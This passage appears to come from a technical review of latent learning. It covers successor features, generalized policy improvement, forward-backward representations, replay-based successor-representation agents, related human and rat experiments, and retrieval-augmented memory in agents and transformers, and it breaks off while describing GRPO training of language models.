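Barreto and colleagues use hunger and thirst as an example of changing weights. Suppose the corridor has water in s2 and food in s4. For an agent that always moves right, the successor features of s1 are 0.729 for food and 0.9 for water. Weights of 1 for food and 0 for water give s1 a value of 0.729, and the reverse gives 0.9. If the agent is hungry and a little thirsty, the weights might be 1 and 0.5, which give 0.729 + 0.45 = 1.179. The agent needs no new experience of the corridor to compute these values.

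It learns ψ with the same type of update as values, using each feature in place of a reward:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α [ φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a) ].

To find the weights for a new task, the agent records features and rewards on some steps and fits w by regression, for example by minimizing the sum of (r − φ · w)². If eating gives a reward of 1 and drinking gives 0.5, one sample of each is enough. Without noise, d samples with linearly independent feature vectors determine all d weights, even in an environment with millions of states. But the agent can't learn the value of water from samples that contain only food, so it may have to travel to get the samples it needs. If the designer supplies w, adaptation is zero-shot.

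### Combining stored policies

Multiplying ψ by new weights gives the value of an old policy in a new task. The best policy for that task may be quite different, and the stored predictions describe the future only under the old one. Barreto and colleagues get around part of this problem by storing successor features for several policies. When the weights change, the agent evaluates every stored policy under the new weights. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

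π(s) = the action a that maximizes max_i [ ψ_i(s, a) · w ].

They call this generalized policy improvement. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) calls the preceding step, the multiplication by w, generalized policy evaluation.

In an invented example, five squares lie in a row, with food in square 1 and water in square 5. Entering either of these two squares ends the episode. The agent has stored two policies from earlier tasks, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The table gives the successor features of each possible move, with food first and water second.

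| Square | Next move | If the agent then always goes left | If it then always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | right | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| 3 | left | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.729) |
| 3 | right | (0.729, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| 4 | left | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| 4 | right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If food and water are each worth 1, the agent in square 2 compares 1 for going left with 0.81 for going right, and goes left. In square 4 it goes right. It therefore always heads for the nearer reward, which neither stored policy does.

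Now suppose both are poisoned, so each is worth −1. In square 2, going left gives −1 and going right gives −0.81, so the agent turns back. It also turns back in square 4, and in square 3 the two directions tie at −0.729. The agent therefore moves back and forth among the middle squares and never reaches the poison, although both of its stored policies lead to it.

Barreto and colleagues prove that this method can't go far wrong compared with the policies it starts from. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, the new policy satisfies

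Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

for every state and action. In words, the new policy does at least as well as whichever stored policy is best from that point, apart from a penalty for estimation error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.2. This promises little if all the stored policies are bad at the new task.

Their other bound compares the new policy with the best possible one. Suppose the stored policies are optimal for earlier tasks with weights w_j, and the new task has weights w. The new policy then falls short of the optimum by at most

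[ 2 / (1 − γ) ] × ( φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε ),

where φ_max is the greatest length that a feature vector can have and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance to the most similar earlier task. If γ is 0.9, φ_max is 1, w has length 1 and the estimates are exact, a distance of 0.05 limits the shortfall to 1, while the best conceivable return is 10. At a distance of 0.5 the limit is 10 and the guarantee is almost useless. The bound does help with storage, however. An agent with limited memory can save a new set of successor features only when the new weights are far from all the ones it already has.

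### Four rooms and 250 tasks

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space with four connected rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up three kinds of objects on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew a new reward for each kind at random between −1 and 1, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. The agent went through 250 tasks, or 5 million steps in all. After each task it stored its successor features and began learning a new set.

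Averaged over 30 runs, agents with successor features earned more than twice the return of agents that reused their old policies without them. Those agents earned about twice as much as a plain Q-learner, so the successor-feature agents earned roughly four times as much as the Q-learner or more.

This is strong evidence that the method speeds up learning across a series of related tasks. It provides less evidence about latent learning, because every stored policy came from practice on a rewarded task. The average return also reflects everything the agent learned during the 20,000 steps after each change, so it doesn't measure how well the agent did on its first attempt.

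### Which features to store

Barreto and colleagues point out that reward can always be written as a weighted sum of features, because a designer can make the reward itself one of the features. This requires knowing the task in advance. In the five squares, suppose a new task gives a reward of 1 for entering square 3. The food and water features are both zero on that step, so no choice of weights can produce the reward. It lies outside the span of the features, which is the set of all rewards they can express. Regression returns a weight of zero for both features, so every action has an estimated value of zero and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

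A small mismatch does less damage. If the weighted features differ from the true reward by at most δ on each step, the estimated value of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), and this error can replace ε in the first bound. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) also reports that guarantees are possible for tasks outside the span. But the penalty can be much larger than the mismatch. With γ = 0.9, a mismatch of 0.01 per step becomes an error of up to 0.1 in the values and a penalty of up to 2.

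An agent can also learn its features. In the four-room test, one group of agents received features that predicted the reward exactly, while another learned features from data a Q-learner collected during the first 20 tasks. The learned features worked well, and agents that used them seemed to reach good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were nonzero almost everywhere, while the exact ones were mostly zero, so the learned features gave their agents more frequent feedback.

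What these features contain depends on reward. Training kept whatever helped predict the first 20 rewards and did nothing to preserve information irrelevant to them. This caused no trouble in the experiment because all 250 tasks involved the same three kinds of object and the same goal. If a later task had rewarded the agent for standing in a particular corner, the features might well have contained nothing about corners. An agent can therefore explore a new building without reward and learn accurate successor features for it, but still be limited by the rewards that shaped its features earlier.

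Features that a designer chooses can contain the test tasks too. Barreto and colleagues also trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, using the negative distances to all 12 as features. Its performance improved on the other 8 as well, which it had never practised, but the features it was learning to predict already included the reward for each of them.

One feature per state would let the agent express any reward that depends on the state, but with camera images or continuous positions this would take an enormous or even infinite number of features. An agent that doesn't know its future tasks therefore has to decide which differences between states to ignore, using some basis other than reward.

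### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, use the environment's own dynamics as that basis. Their agent learns its features and a whole family of policies together, from unrewarded steps. Each policy has a label z, a list of d numbers. A forward network F summarizes where a state and action lead under policy π_z, and a backward network B summarizes how the agent can get to a state. The agent trains them so that

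M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. (In the original version, B also takes the action as an input.) Policy π_z always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Because d is much smaller than the number of states, the networks can't reproduce every detail of the successor table, and training favours whatever best accounts for long-run movement through the environment. When a reward arrives, the agent multiplies B(s) by the reward for each of a sample of stored states, averages the results, and uses this average, z_R, as its label. With an exact fit, F(s, a, z_R) · z_R is the true value of each action under policy π_{z_R} for the new reward. Since that policy already picks the action with the highest such value, no change of action can improve it, and it is optimal. The agent doesn't need to plan or practise.

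In a finite environment, an exact fit is possible if d is larger than the number of state–action pairs. A smaller d loses some information about the reward, and Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. The span problem therefore remains, though earlier rewards no longer determine which rewards fall outside the span. The method also needs a separate process for exploration, and z_R must be averaged over the state distribution used in training, so an agent that can observe rewards only by acting has to run its exploration policy again for a while. Training is also awkward because F and the policies depend on each other. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler one-step version, which takes the next action from the recorded data during training and derives the policies from the result.

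The largest tests so far involve humanoid bodies. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained a simulated human figure, Meta Motivo, for 30 million steps without any task reward (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). They then gave it 45 reward functions for movements at various speeds and heights. Without further training, it averaged 61 percent of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm they had trained from scratch on each reward separately. A larger model reached 72 percent. Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds per task to label stored states with rewards, compute z and run the episode. Fifty human judges found that the original model and TD3 performed the intended behaviours about equally often, so part of the score gap may reflect how precisely TD3 exploited each reward function. But Meta Motivo also learned from about 29 hours of recorded human movement,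 with an intrinsic reward for moving like the people recorded. That reward steered its exploration and policies towards things people do, and the model struggled with tasks far from the recordings, such as movements on the ground.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Given simple reward functions, the robot sat, crouched, walked at a requested speed and raised its arms. Adding two rewards made it walk backward with its arms up. These demonstrations were qualitative, and training included penalties for undesirable behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit. In simulation, the version that ran on the robot scored about 26 percent lower on reward tasks than one with complete information and unvarying physics. With a 4-kilogram weight strapped to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. The researchers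 then searched for a better z without changing any network weights, and the robot stood on one leg for more than 15 seconds.

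## How behaviour during exploration limits later reuse

Successor predictions depend on how the agent behaves as well as on its environment, so they can mislead an agent that later has to behave differently. Suppose an agent starts at S and can go to A or B, each of which has a left and a right exit. It first explores at random while every exit is empty, and learns how often it leaves by each one. Ignoring discounting, it stores these predictions:

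| From | A's left exit | A's right exit | B's left exit | B's right exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The designer then puts a reward of 10 behind A's left exit, nothing behind its right exit, and 6 behind each of B's exits. The agent multiplies its predictions by these rewards and gets 5 for A and 6 for B. It goes to B and earns 6, although going to A and turning left would have earned 10.

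The stored predictions contain no reward, and they are correct for an agent that moves at random. If this agent were already at A, it would turn left, but its value for A still assumes that it chooses a direction there by coin toss. This is policy dependence, meaning that a successor representation describes the future only under the policy for which the agent learned it. Going to B still earns more than the 5.5 that random behaviour would earn on average. Generalized policy improvement, which acts on the best of several stored policies, guarantees no more than that when the agent has stored only one policy.

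A habit formed without any reward can help with one later reward and hurt with another. If the agent turns left at A with probability p while exploring, and the 10 is later placed behind the left exit, it values A at 10p and chooses correctly only if p is above 0.6. An agent that turned left 70 percent of the time would value A at 7 and find the best route. If the designer had put the 10 behind the right exit instead, the same agent would value A at 3 and wrongly go to B.

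A one-step model doesn't have this problem. It records that turning left at A leads to the left exit, which is true however often the agent turned left. When the agent plans, it takes the better of the two exits and values A at 10.

### Three tests and three algorithms

Predictions learned from random movement were good enough in the latent-learning test by Russek and colleagues, where the maze had only one reward. The agent in the two-branch example would also choose correctly if the 10 were the only reward, since A would be worth 5 and B nothing. Random behaviour misleads it because averaging A's good exit with its bad one gives A a lower value than the 6 that B reliably offers.

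Russek and colleagues designed a harder test, which they call policy revaluation. The agent explored a 10 by 10 grid at random for 25,000 steps and then learned that one location, R1, held a reward of 10. It made 20 trips to R1, alternating between two starting points, and formed a habit of moving away from the bottom right corner. The researchers then put a reward of 20 in that corner, at R2, and placed the agent there 20 times so that it learned the reward's value. The grid's layout stayed the same. But from one of the starting points, the agent's usual behaviour never led to R2, so its table predicted almost no visits there. The larger reward therefore hardly affected its choice, and it headed for R1.

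This agent, which Russek and colleagues call SR-TD, failed the detour test because it updates its table only from the steps it takes. They also tried two other ways of maintaining the table.

SR-MB stores the probability of each next state and how often it has chosen each action. Before every decision, it combines the two into T, the probabilities of moving between states under its old policy, and recomputes the whole table from M = (I − γT)⁻¹. Blocking a passage therefore changes the predictions for every square that used to lead through it, so SR-MB passes the detour test. It fails policy revaluation because T still reflects the old policy.

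SR-MB fails here because Russek and colleagues assumed that the brain predicts future states before it takes reward into account, so the agent can't use reward to decide which actions to predict. Without this restriction, SR-MB could find the route to R2 by ordinary planning, since it has a complete one-step model. Designers of artificial agents needn't accept the restriction.

SR-Dyna adds replay. It records its transitions, and between decisions it draws some of them at random, favouring recent ones, and updates its predictions:

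H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1_{sa} + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

H(s, a) is a row of expected visits, with one entry for each state-action pair, and 1_{sa} marks the current pair. The important term is a*, the action with the highest value in s′ under the current rewards, regardless of what the agent did there. In the two-branch example, replaying the step from S to A replaces the coin toss at A with a left turn. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, this single update raises the value of going to A from 5 to 10.

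In the grid, Russek and colleagues let SR-Dyna replay 10,000 transitions after it had learned about R2, and it then took the shortest path to R2. The table compares SR-Dyna with the other agents and with Dyna-Q, which replays transitions to update values directly.

| Agent | New reward | Blocked passage | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-TD | passes | fails | fails |
| SR-MB | passes | passes | fails |
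| SR-Dyna, enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| SR-Dyna, too little replay | passes | fails | fails |
| Dyna-Q, enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Dyna-Q, too little replay | fails | fails | fails |

Each result comes from 500 simulations. Poor settings could make a successful agent fail, but no setting made an agent succeed where the table lists it as failing. The failures therefore come from what each agent stores and how it updates that information, not from poor tuning.

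After SR-Dyna succeeds, its stored predictions describe a route to R2, so reward has shaped them even though no entry in H is a reward. Only the recorded transitions stay independent of reward, and the agent may need to replay them again if the reward moves again.

### People given the same tests

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that people store successor predictions. In two behavioural studies, people adapted better when rewards changed than when the sequence of events changed. According to Russek and colleagues, people also had more trouble with policy revaluation than with a simple change of reward. This helps to rule out the explanation that people plan with a one-step model but are slow to learn new transitions. Such a planner would struggle with a detour but not with policy revaluation, which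 involves no new transitions.

Momennejad and colleagues describe this pattern as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". The pattern doesn't imply that people use only stored predictions. Russek and colleagues cite a study by Simon and Daw in which people moved through a changing maze, and ordinary planning explained their choices much better than SR-TD did.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, found a different pattern. In it, 520 people played an online game with ten states and four paths. Half were high-risk drinkers, and half of each group played in a virtual bar while the rest played in a virtual apartment. In each round, players had 24 trials to learn the best path, and had to take each path once in the first four. The next nine trials started partway along the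 paths, where players could discover a change in the rewards or transitions. Finally, they chose a path from the original start five times without feedback.

Musial and colleagues first analysed the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, who adapted well to changed rewards but not to changed transitions. After a transition change, they switched paths no more often than players switched by mistake when the best path had stayed the same. A successor representation would produce this pattern. But the players did as well on policy revaluation as on simple reward changes, although they had chosen the path that later became best on only about 1 percent of learning trials. A successor representation learned from their usual choices should have given that path almost no weight.

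Musial and colleagues favour the explanation that players stored predictions of where random behaviour would lead, perhaps during the four forced trials, and kept them as their habits formed. A new reward on a neglected path would then still affect their choices. People may be able to learn such predictions from a single pass through a sequence. Kahn and colleagues found that people responded about 30 milliseconds faster to a stimulus T following S if, in one earlier sequence, S had led to T through another stimulus.

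A planner that learns new transitions slowly would also explain these players' choices. Models with random-policy predictions fitted the choices somewhat better, and players responded faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds, against 576 after reward changes), which Musial and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with planning. But they came up with the random-policy explanation after seeing the data, and they don't claim to have ruled out a planner. They suggest giving players more trials to learn the changed transitions, which would improve a planner's choices but not those of an agent with stored predictions. The two-branch example could be used as another test, since people who rely on random-policy predictions should go to B.

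Musial and colleagues recruited heavy drinkers because of a theory of addiction. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2021) models a person who passes through ten states to reach a reward of 1, such as a drink after work. If the person always moves on to the next state, the first state is worth 0.97⁹, or about 0.76, with a discount factor of 0.97. If the person starts to resist, staying put with probability 0.75 at every step in each state before the last, the reward takes longer to reach and the first state is worth only about 0.35.

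In the model, the person's predictions have become fixed and still assume no resistance. Learning can therefore change only the weight on the reward, and reducing that weight lowers the value of every state, including the last. The reward then exceeds the prediction every time the person gives in, and Shimomura and colleagues propose that this repeated surprise makes the habit harder to break. The model shows how outdated predictions could do harm even when the reward stays the same, but there is little evidence that this happens in drinkers. Musial and colleagues found no more sign of fixed predictions in the high-risk group than in the other group, though both groups adapted less flexibly in the bar than in the apartment.

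### Rats whose unrewarded phase varied

If animals store predictions that depend on their behaviour, the way they explore should affect how quickly they learn later. Menezes and colleagues discuss three rat studies that bear on this.

In one experiment, a group of rats explored a maze on five consecutive days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where food would later appear. Menezes and colleagues call this targeted pre-exposure. A second group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed each rat from wherever it was, which Menezes and colleagues call continuous pre-exposure. Other groups did not explore, or only got used to confinement. Once there was food, the targeted group learned fastest, followed by the continuous group.

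This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Menezes and colleagues call the targeted group's advantage significant, but Croake's review described the differences in the 1946 paper by Karn and Porter as not statistically significant. Menezes and colleagues list that paper in their references, although they attribute the study to Karn and Munn. Even if the advantage is real, being taken out of the maze at the future food location may have acted as a reward, as it may have for Blodgett's rats.

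In 1982, Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. Beforehand, they repeatedly exposed one group to the platform in its later position and another to a platform in the wrong position, while a third group experienced only an unrelated pool in another room. The first group learned the task much faster than the others. The second group was initially slower than the third, but overtook it after finding the correct position. This would be expected if these rats had learned the layout of the pool, which helped them, but also a tendency to go to one place, which initially slowed them down. However, the exposure phase was hardly unrewarded, because the platform let the rats get out of the water.

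In 1933, Daub studied how one-way doors affect latent learning. Some rats first explored a maze without working doors, and others did not explore it. When the doors stayed open in the learning phase, the rats that had explored did better. When the doors worked, so that rats could only move forward, the two groups performed almost identically. Exploration had apparently taught the rats to avoid retracing their steps, which the doors made unnecessary.

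### Three ways to explore the same simulated maze

To test whether policy dependence could explain these results, Menezes and colleagues varied how their simulated agents spent the 50 unrewarded trials. Targeted agents always started from the same place, and each of these trials ended at the future goal or at a step limit. Continuous agents started from several places, including the goal, and explored until the step limit (300 steps in the open field). In the open field, a third group had mistargeted pre-exposure, in which trials ended somewhere other than the later reward location.

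All three groups then learned faster than agents with no earlier exposure. Targeted agents had the largest advantage, although they had explored for no more steps than continuous agents. The other two groups needed more trials at first. With images as input, mistargeted agents did worse than even the unexposed agents in some of the first rewarded trials, much like Sutherland and Linggard's rats.

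To find out why, Menezes and colleagues took the predictions each agent had stored before the reward appeared and multiplied them by a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. This shows what the agent would do if it already knew where the reward was. In Tolman's maze, the targeted agents' predictions favoured the correct action more often than the continuous agents'. Near the goal, they were also closer to those of an agent that had finished training on the reward. The mistargeted agents' predictions had a similar structure, but it was centred on the wrong place.

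The targeted agents also had an advantage because they replayed steps from the goal to itself, while the continuous agents did not. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that leads to itself forever gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 expected discounted visits instead of 1. Every state from which the agent can reach the goal then has an entry for the goal that is ten times as large. In an exact table, this would not change which action looks best when the goal holds the only reward. In a neural network, a larger number may be easier to distinguish from approximation errors, which could account for some of the difference between targeted and continuous agents.

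Menezes and colleagues report that agents without the replay failed to master the task. In the version of Tolman's maze, pre-exposed agents without the replay still improved earlier than unexposed ones, so latent learning doesn't depend entirely on it. But both groups learned more slowly and less stably than with it. These checks don't show whether targeted agents would still outperform continuous ones if neither had the replay.

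A little reward information may also have affected the unrewarded phase. The agents learned to predict zero reward everywhere, but their estimates were only close to zero. Menezes and colleagues suggest that these small errors, combined with the high expected number of visits to the goal, made the targeted agents slightly more likely to go there. For example, if the estimated reward at the goal is 0.01 and the expected number of visits is 10, the goal appears to be worth 0.1. This explanation works only if the errors at the goal tended to be positive, because negative errors would push the agents away.

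How agents chose actions also mattered. Most of the simulations used a rule that picks the action with the highest value 70 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. When two values are nearly equal, this rule still favours the slightly higher one, so an agent can keep entering the same dead end. A softmax rule, which gives similar values similar probabilities, narrowed the gap between the targeted agents and the other groups, but the targeted agents were still the fastest.

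Menezes and colleagues then ran the same experiment on Dyna-DQN, a version of Dyna that stores action values in a neural network. The kind of pre-exposure made no visible difference. They conclude that the earlier differences come from the policy dependence of the successor representation and not from reinforcement learning in general. This fits the theory, but Dyna-DQN is a poor stand-in for an agent that has learned a good one-step model. Menezes and colleagues report that it failed to build a transition model in the pre-exposure phase of the door experiment, and an agent that learns little from exploration will be insensitive to how it explored.

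The door experiment used the version of Tolman's maze with a limit of 500 steps per trial. When neither phase had doors, pre-exposed agents did better than unexposed ones, but neither group mastered the task. Both groups improved greatly when the learning phase had doors. Unexposed agents still took longer to reach the same performance, whereas Daub's two groups of rats had been almost equal.

Unlike Daub, Menezes and colleagues also tested using the doors only during exploration. After the doors were removed, agents with a successor representation mastered the maze about as well as unexposed agents that had doors throughout learning. Dyna-DQN did not benefit. The doors had made the agents move forward, so the successor representation predicted forward movement, which happened to lead to the goal. Those predictions would probably have been much less useful if the reward had appeared at the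 entrance.

Knowledge gained without reward can still suit some rewards better than others. A designer who ends each exploration episode at the future goal, or installs doors that lead there, gives the agent an advantage on the later task without giving it a reward. The experiment then overstates how well the agent would do on a task that nobody had in mind during exploration. A fairer measure would average the results over many reward locations, each tested after the same exploration phase.

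### What replay and several stored policies can repair

An agent's behaviour during exploration limits later reuse because it determines which transitions the agent has seen and how the agent averages over them when it predicts the future. Replay can correct the averages using transitions the agent has already seen. SR-Dyna could find its way to the larger reward because its 25,000 steps of random exploration had covered the whole maze, including the corner it later avoided.

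Replay takes time, and each SR-Dyna update changes a whole row of predictions, whereas a Dyna-Q update changes one number. In a grid of 100 squares with up to four actions each, a row has up to 400 entries. However, SR-Dyna can respond to a simple change of reward before it has replayed anything. Russek and colleagues chose which transitions to replay almost at random, and they expect a better order to reduce the computation needed, as it does in Dyna.

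A proposed test in animals is to prevent replay, which should impair detours and policy revaluation but not adaptation to simple changes of reward. In earlier studies, suppressing the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay slowed rats' learning of spatial tasks. But Dyna-Q would also learn more slowly without replay, so this result doesn't show which kind of knowledge replay updates. The usual detour experiments don't show this either, because the animals generally walk from the start to the barrier, and even SR-TD can learn from that walk that the squares along the way no longer lead to the goal.

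An agent that stores predictions for several policies can adapt to new rewards without replay. Suppose the agent in the two-branch example has separate predictions for always turning left and always turning right at A and B. Under the left-turning policy, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, so the agent goes to A. If the 10 moves to A's right exit, the right-turning policy gives A the same value. These two policies are enough for any rewards behind the four exits, because the agent chooses freely at S and each policy covers one exit from A and one from B.

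However, the number of policies an agent must store can grow quickly. Ten two-way choices in a row lead to 1,024 exits, and an agent that stores only fixed routes needs 512 policies to be sure of valuing the best exit correctly. Forward-backward representations avoid storing each policy separately but can lose some detail about the reward.

Neither method can supply experience the agent never had. If the agent never turned left at A while exploring, it has no such transition to replay and no stored policy whose predictions include the left exit. Even if the designer announces a reward of 10 at that exit, the agent has to explore again to learn how to reach it.

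## Latent learning in memory-based agents and language models

An agent that learns a world model or successor features condenses its experience before it knows how it will use it. An agent can also keep a record of particular events, which psychologists call episodic memory, and consult it once a goal makes some of them relevant. It then doesn't have to predict its future tasks, but it needs room to store many events and a way to find the relevant ones.

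In a common design, the record is a table with one row for each moment, and each row is a list of numbers describing what the agent observed. To search the table, the agent produces a list of the same length, called a key, and compares it with every row:

similarity = k · m_i / ( ‖k‖ ‖m_i‖ )

Here k is the key and m_i is row i. The similarity is 1 if k and m_i are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The agent then retrieves an average of the most similar rows.

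Suppose four numbers record whether the agent sees a red ball, sees a blue cube, is in the left arm of a maze, and is in the right arm. It once saw the ball on the left, stored as the row (1, 0, 1, 0), and the cube on the right, stored as (0, 1, 0, 1). When the ball later becomes the goal, the agent searches with the key (1, 0, 0, 0). The similarity is 0.71 for the row with the ball and 0 for the other, so the agent retrieves the first row, which includes "left". Neither row contains a reward, and one visit to each arm was enough. Dyna also stores transitions, but it uses them to update values, whereas here the policy takes the retrieved row directly as input.

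### MERLIN in a T-maze

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, gave an agent called MERLIN a memory of this kind and tested it for latent learning. Each episode took place in a simulated 3D world and had three phases:

- In a T-maze, the agent collected four apples worth 1 point each. The room at the end of each arm held a random object, which the agent could see but not collect.
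- The agent then walked down a long corridor and collected more apples.
- Back in the T-maze, a glass box displayed one of the two objects. Doors now hid both rooms, and the agent could open only one. The object in the box was worth 10 points and the other cost 3.

The agent therefore had to remember which object was in which arm, although this information had been useless when it saw the objects. Guessing earns 3.5 points on average.

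Two comparison agents, one of which also had a large external memory, chose at random in the last phase. They learned what to store from reward alone, so training had to trace a good or bad choice back to the moment when the agent stored the relevant information. It could trace back only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. The corridor took longer than that, so the agents could not learn to remember the objects from choosing the wrong door. On some other tasks, extending the limit tenfold helped the comparison agent with the external memory, but it never caught up with MERLIN.

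MERLIN learned to choose the correct room. It uses a separate network to compress each observation from roughly 10,000 numbers to 200. This network learns by reconstructing observations and predicting what comes next, much like the world model in Plan2Explore, and it writes the compressed observations to memory. The policy can read the memory, but training the policy doesn't change what the network stores. Each row also contains a summary of what happened afterwards,

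(1 − γ) Σ_{t′>t} γ^{t′−t} z_{t′},

where z_t is the compressed observation at step t. This is close to a set of successor features measured on a single episode. In another task, the agent had to find out which objects were worth collecting. From this summary, a simple classifier could tell whether an object had turned out to be good with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent from the observation alone.

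Wayne and colleagues also checked whether MERLIN used its memory in the T-maze. At the start of the last phase, the policy read most strongly from a memory row that the separate network had written when the agent approached the same object in the first phase. A classifier could predict the correct arm almost perfectly from what the memory returned, although the analysis excluded episodes in which the agent failed to reach the goal.

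The test resembles Seward's 1949 experiment with two boxes, but his rats had never practised the choice. MERLIN had gone through all three phases in many training episodes, with different objects, and had earned 10 points for each correct choice, so it had many chances to learn that the objects would matter. The apples also make the design more like Thistlethwaite's Type IV, in which rats look for one thing in a maze that contains another, than like Blodgett's empty maze.

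MERLIN's memory is also shaped by reward, because the network that writes it also learns to predict future reward. The agent did worse on the tasks where Wayne and colleagues removed this prediction. The T-maze result therefore shows that an agent can remember, after one exposure, facts that had no value at the time, but not that it would do so without having been rewarded for it in earlier episodes.

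### Knowledge that a network has but can't use

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (*Latent learning*, 2025) define latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful for a different one later. This definition allows reward during learning. Their networks receive a training signal throughout, but they aren't trained to use the information in the later task.

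They illustrate the problem with a model that has read "Plato taught Aristotle" during training. Whether it can answer a question about this fact depends on the question's direction (whom Plato taught or who taught Aristotle) and on whether the sentence is in its context, the text it is given when it answers.

| Question | Sentence in the context | Sentence seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | correct | correct |
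| Who taught Aristotle? | correct | usually wrong |

The model has learned the fact and can reverse sentences, but it can reverse this fact only when the sentence stating it is in its context. More generally, Lampinen and colleagues argue that when a network trains on an experience x with a task t, its weights come to encode the answer for t, but usually not the answer that x implies for another task t′, even if the network has learned t′ from other examples.

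To test this, they trained transformers from scratch, so that no earlier training could supply the answers. One test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 input symbols into output symbols. The network was trained on every codebook's full definition and on messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. After training, the network could reproduce these definitions. It could also encode the withheld symbols when the definition was in its context, but it scored close to zero when the definition wasn't there. It would presumably have done better if it had written out the definition before encoding the message, because the definition would then have been in its context.

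Another test used 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included all of them in one direction and all but 200 in reverse. The network again scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, despite training on the other 19,800.

A third test comes closer to Tolman's experiments. An agent moved through mazes made up of small rooms and saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, the agent had to find 15 of them, and it often passed the other 5 on the way. Lampinen and colleagues then asked it to find those 5. One version learned by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes, and another by imitating optimal routes in 100. Both did much worse on those 5 objects than on the 15 they had trained to find. They still succeeded sometimes, since an agent can find some objects by wandering.

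### What retrieval restores

Lampinen and colleagues then placed stored episodes in the network's context, both in training and at test. At least one episode was relevant to the question, and in most tests the others were random distractors. With retrieval, the network did very well on the withheld code symbols and the missing reversals. It also did significantly better on the neglected objects in the mazes, but still far worse than on the practised ones. A relevant episode may show where an object is, but the agent still has to work out a long series of moves to reach it.

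Two controls make it unlikely that retrieval helped merely by giving the network more data. In one, a network without retrieval trained on much larger batches. In the other, the network retrieved only irrelevant episodes. Neither control notably improved performance on the withheld information.

The network also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. In the main experiments, some training examples contained both the information and a question that required it, such as a fact followed by its reversal. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these examples, retrieval raised the score only to about 12 percent on reversals and 6 percent on codebooks. The reinforcement-learning agent also failed on the neglected objects when each training episode had one goal rather than five in the same maze.

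These results are an upper limit on what retrieval can do, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the relevant episodes for the network. They call this oracle retrieval and say they deliberately avoided the problem of finding the right memory. In the imitation version of the maze test, they even had to select episodes that began near the agent's current position. A real agent would have to find such an episode among all its past experiences.

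The experiments also don't rule out latent learning in network weights. The maze agents learned which action to take for each goal. They also learned to reconstruct or predict their observations, but they didn't plan with those predictions. Plan2Explore uses the weights of its world model to store what follows each action, and in 2020 it could perform many tasks it had never practised. A fairer comparison of weights with stored episodes would also test an agent that plans with a world model in the same mazes.

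Associations can also partly make up for a lack of retrieval. In a test with facts about a hierarchy of categories, the network without retrieval reversed many relations correctly when similar entities had similar properties. If all birds have wings, for example, it can infer that eagles do without using any particular sentence about eagles. Retrieval had a clearer advantage once the researchers removed most of these cues, though it was still modest.

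Another solution is to rehearse possible future questions during training. This avoids the search at test time, but it requires guessing which questions will come up. Animals may use both methods. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory, performs the retrieval. The evidence from rats is mixed. A 1968 study found no latent learning after damage to the hippocampus, but a 1982 study found it.

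### A claim about language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim that language models show the same pattern as Tolman's rats. They took models from the Llama and Qwen families that had already been through pretraining and instruction training, and trained them further on mathematics problems with a method called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, four in this case, and each correct answer earns a reward. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

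A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens, or pieces of text, more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.

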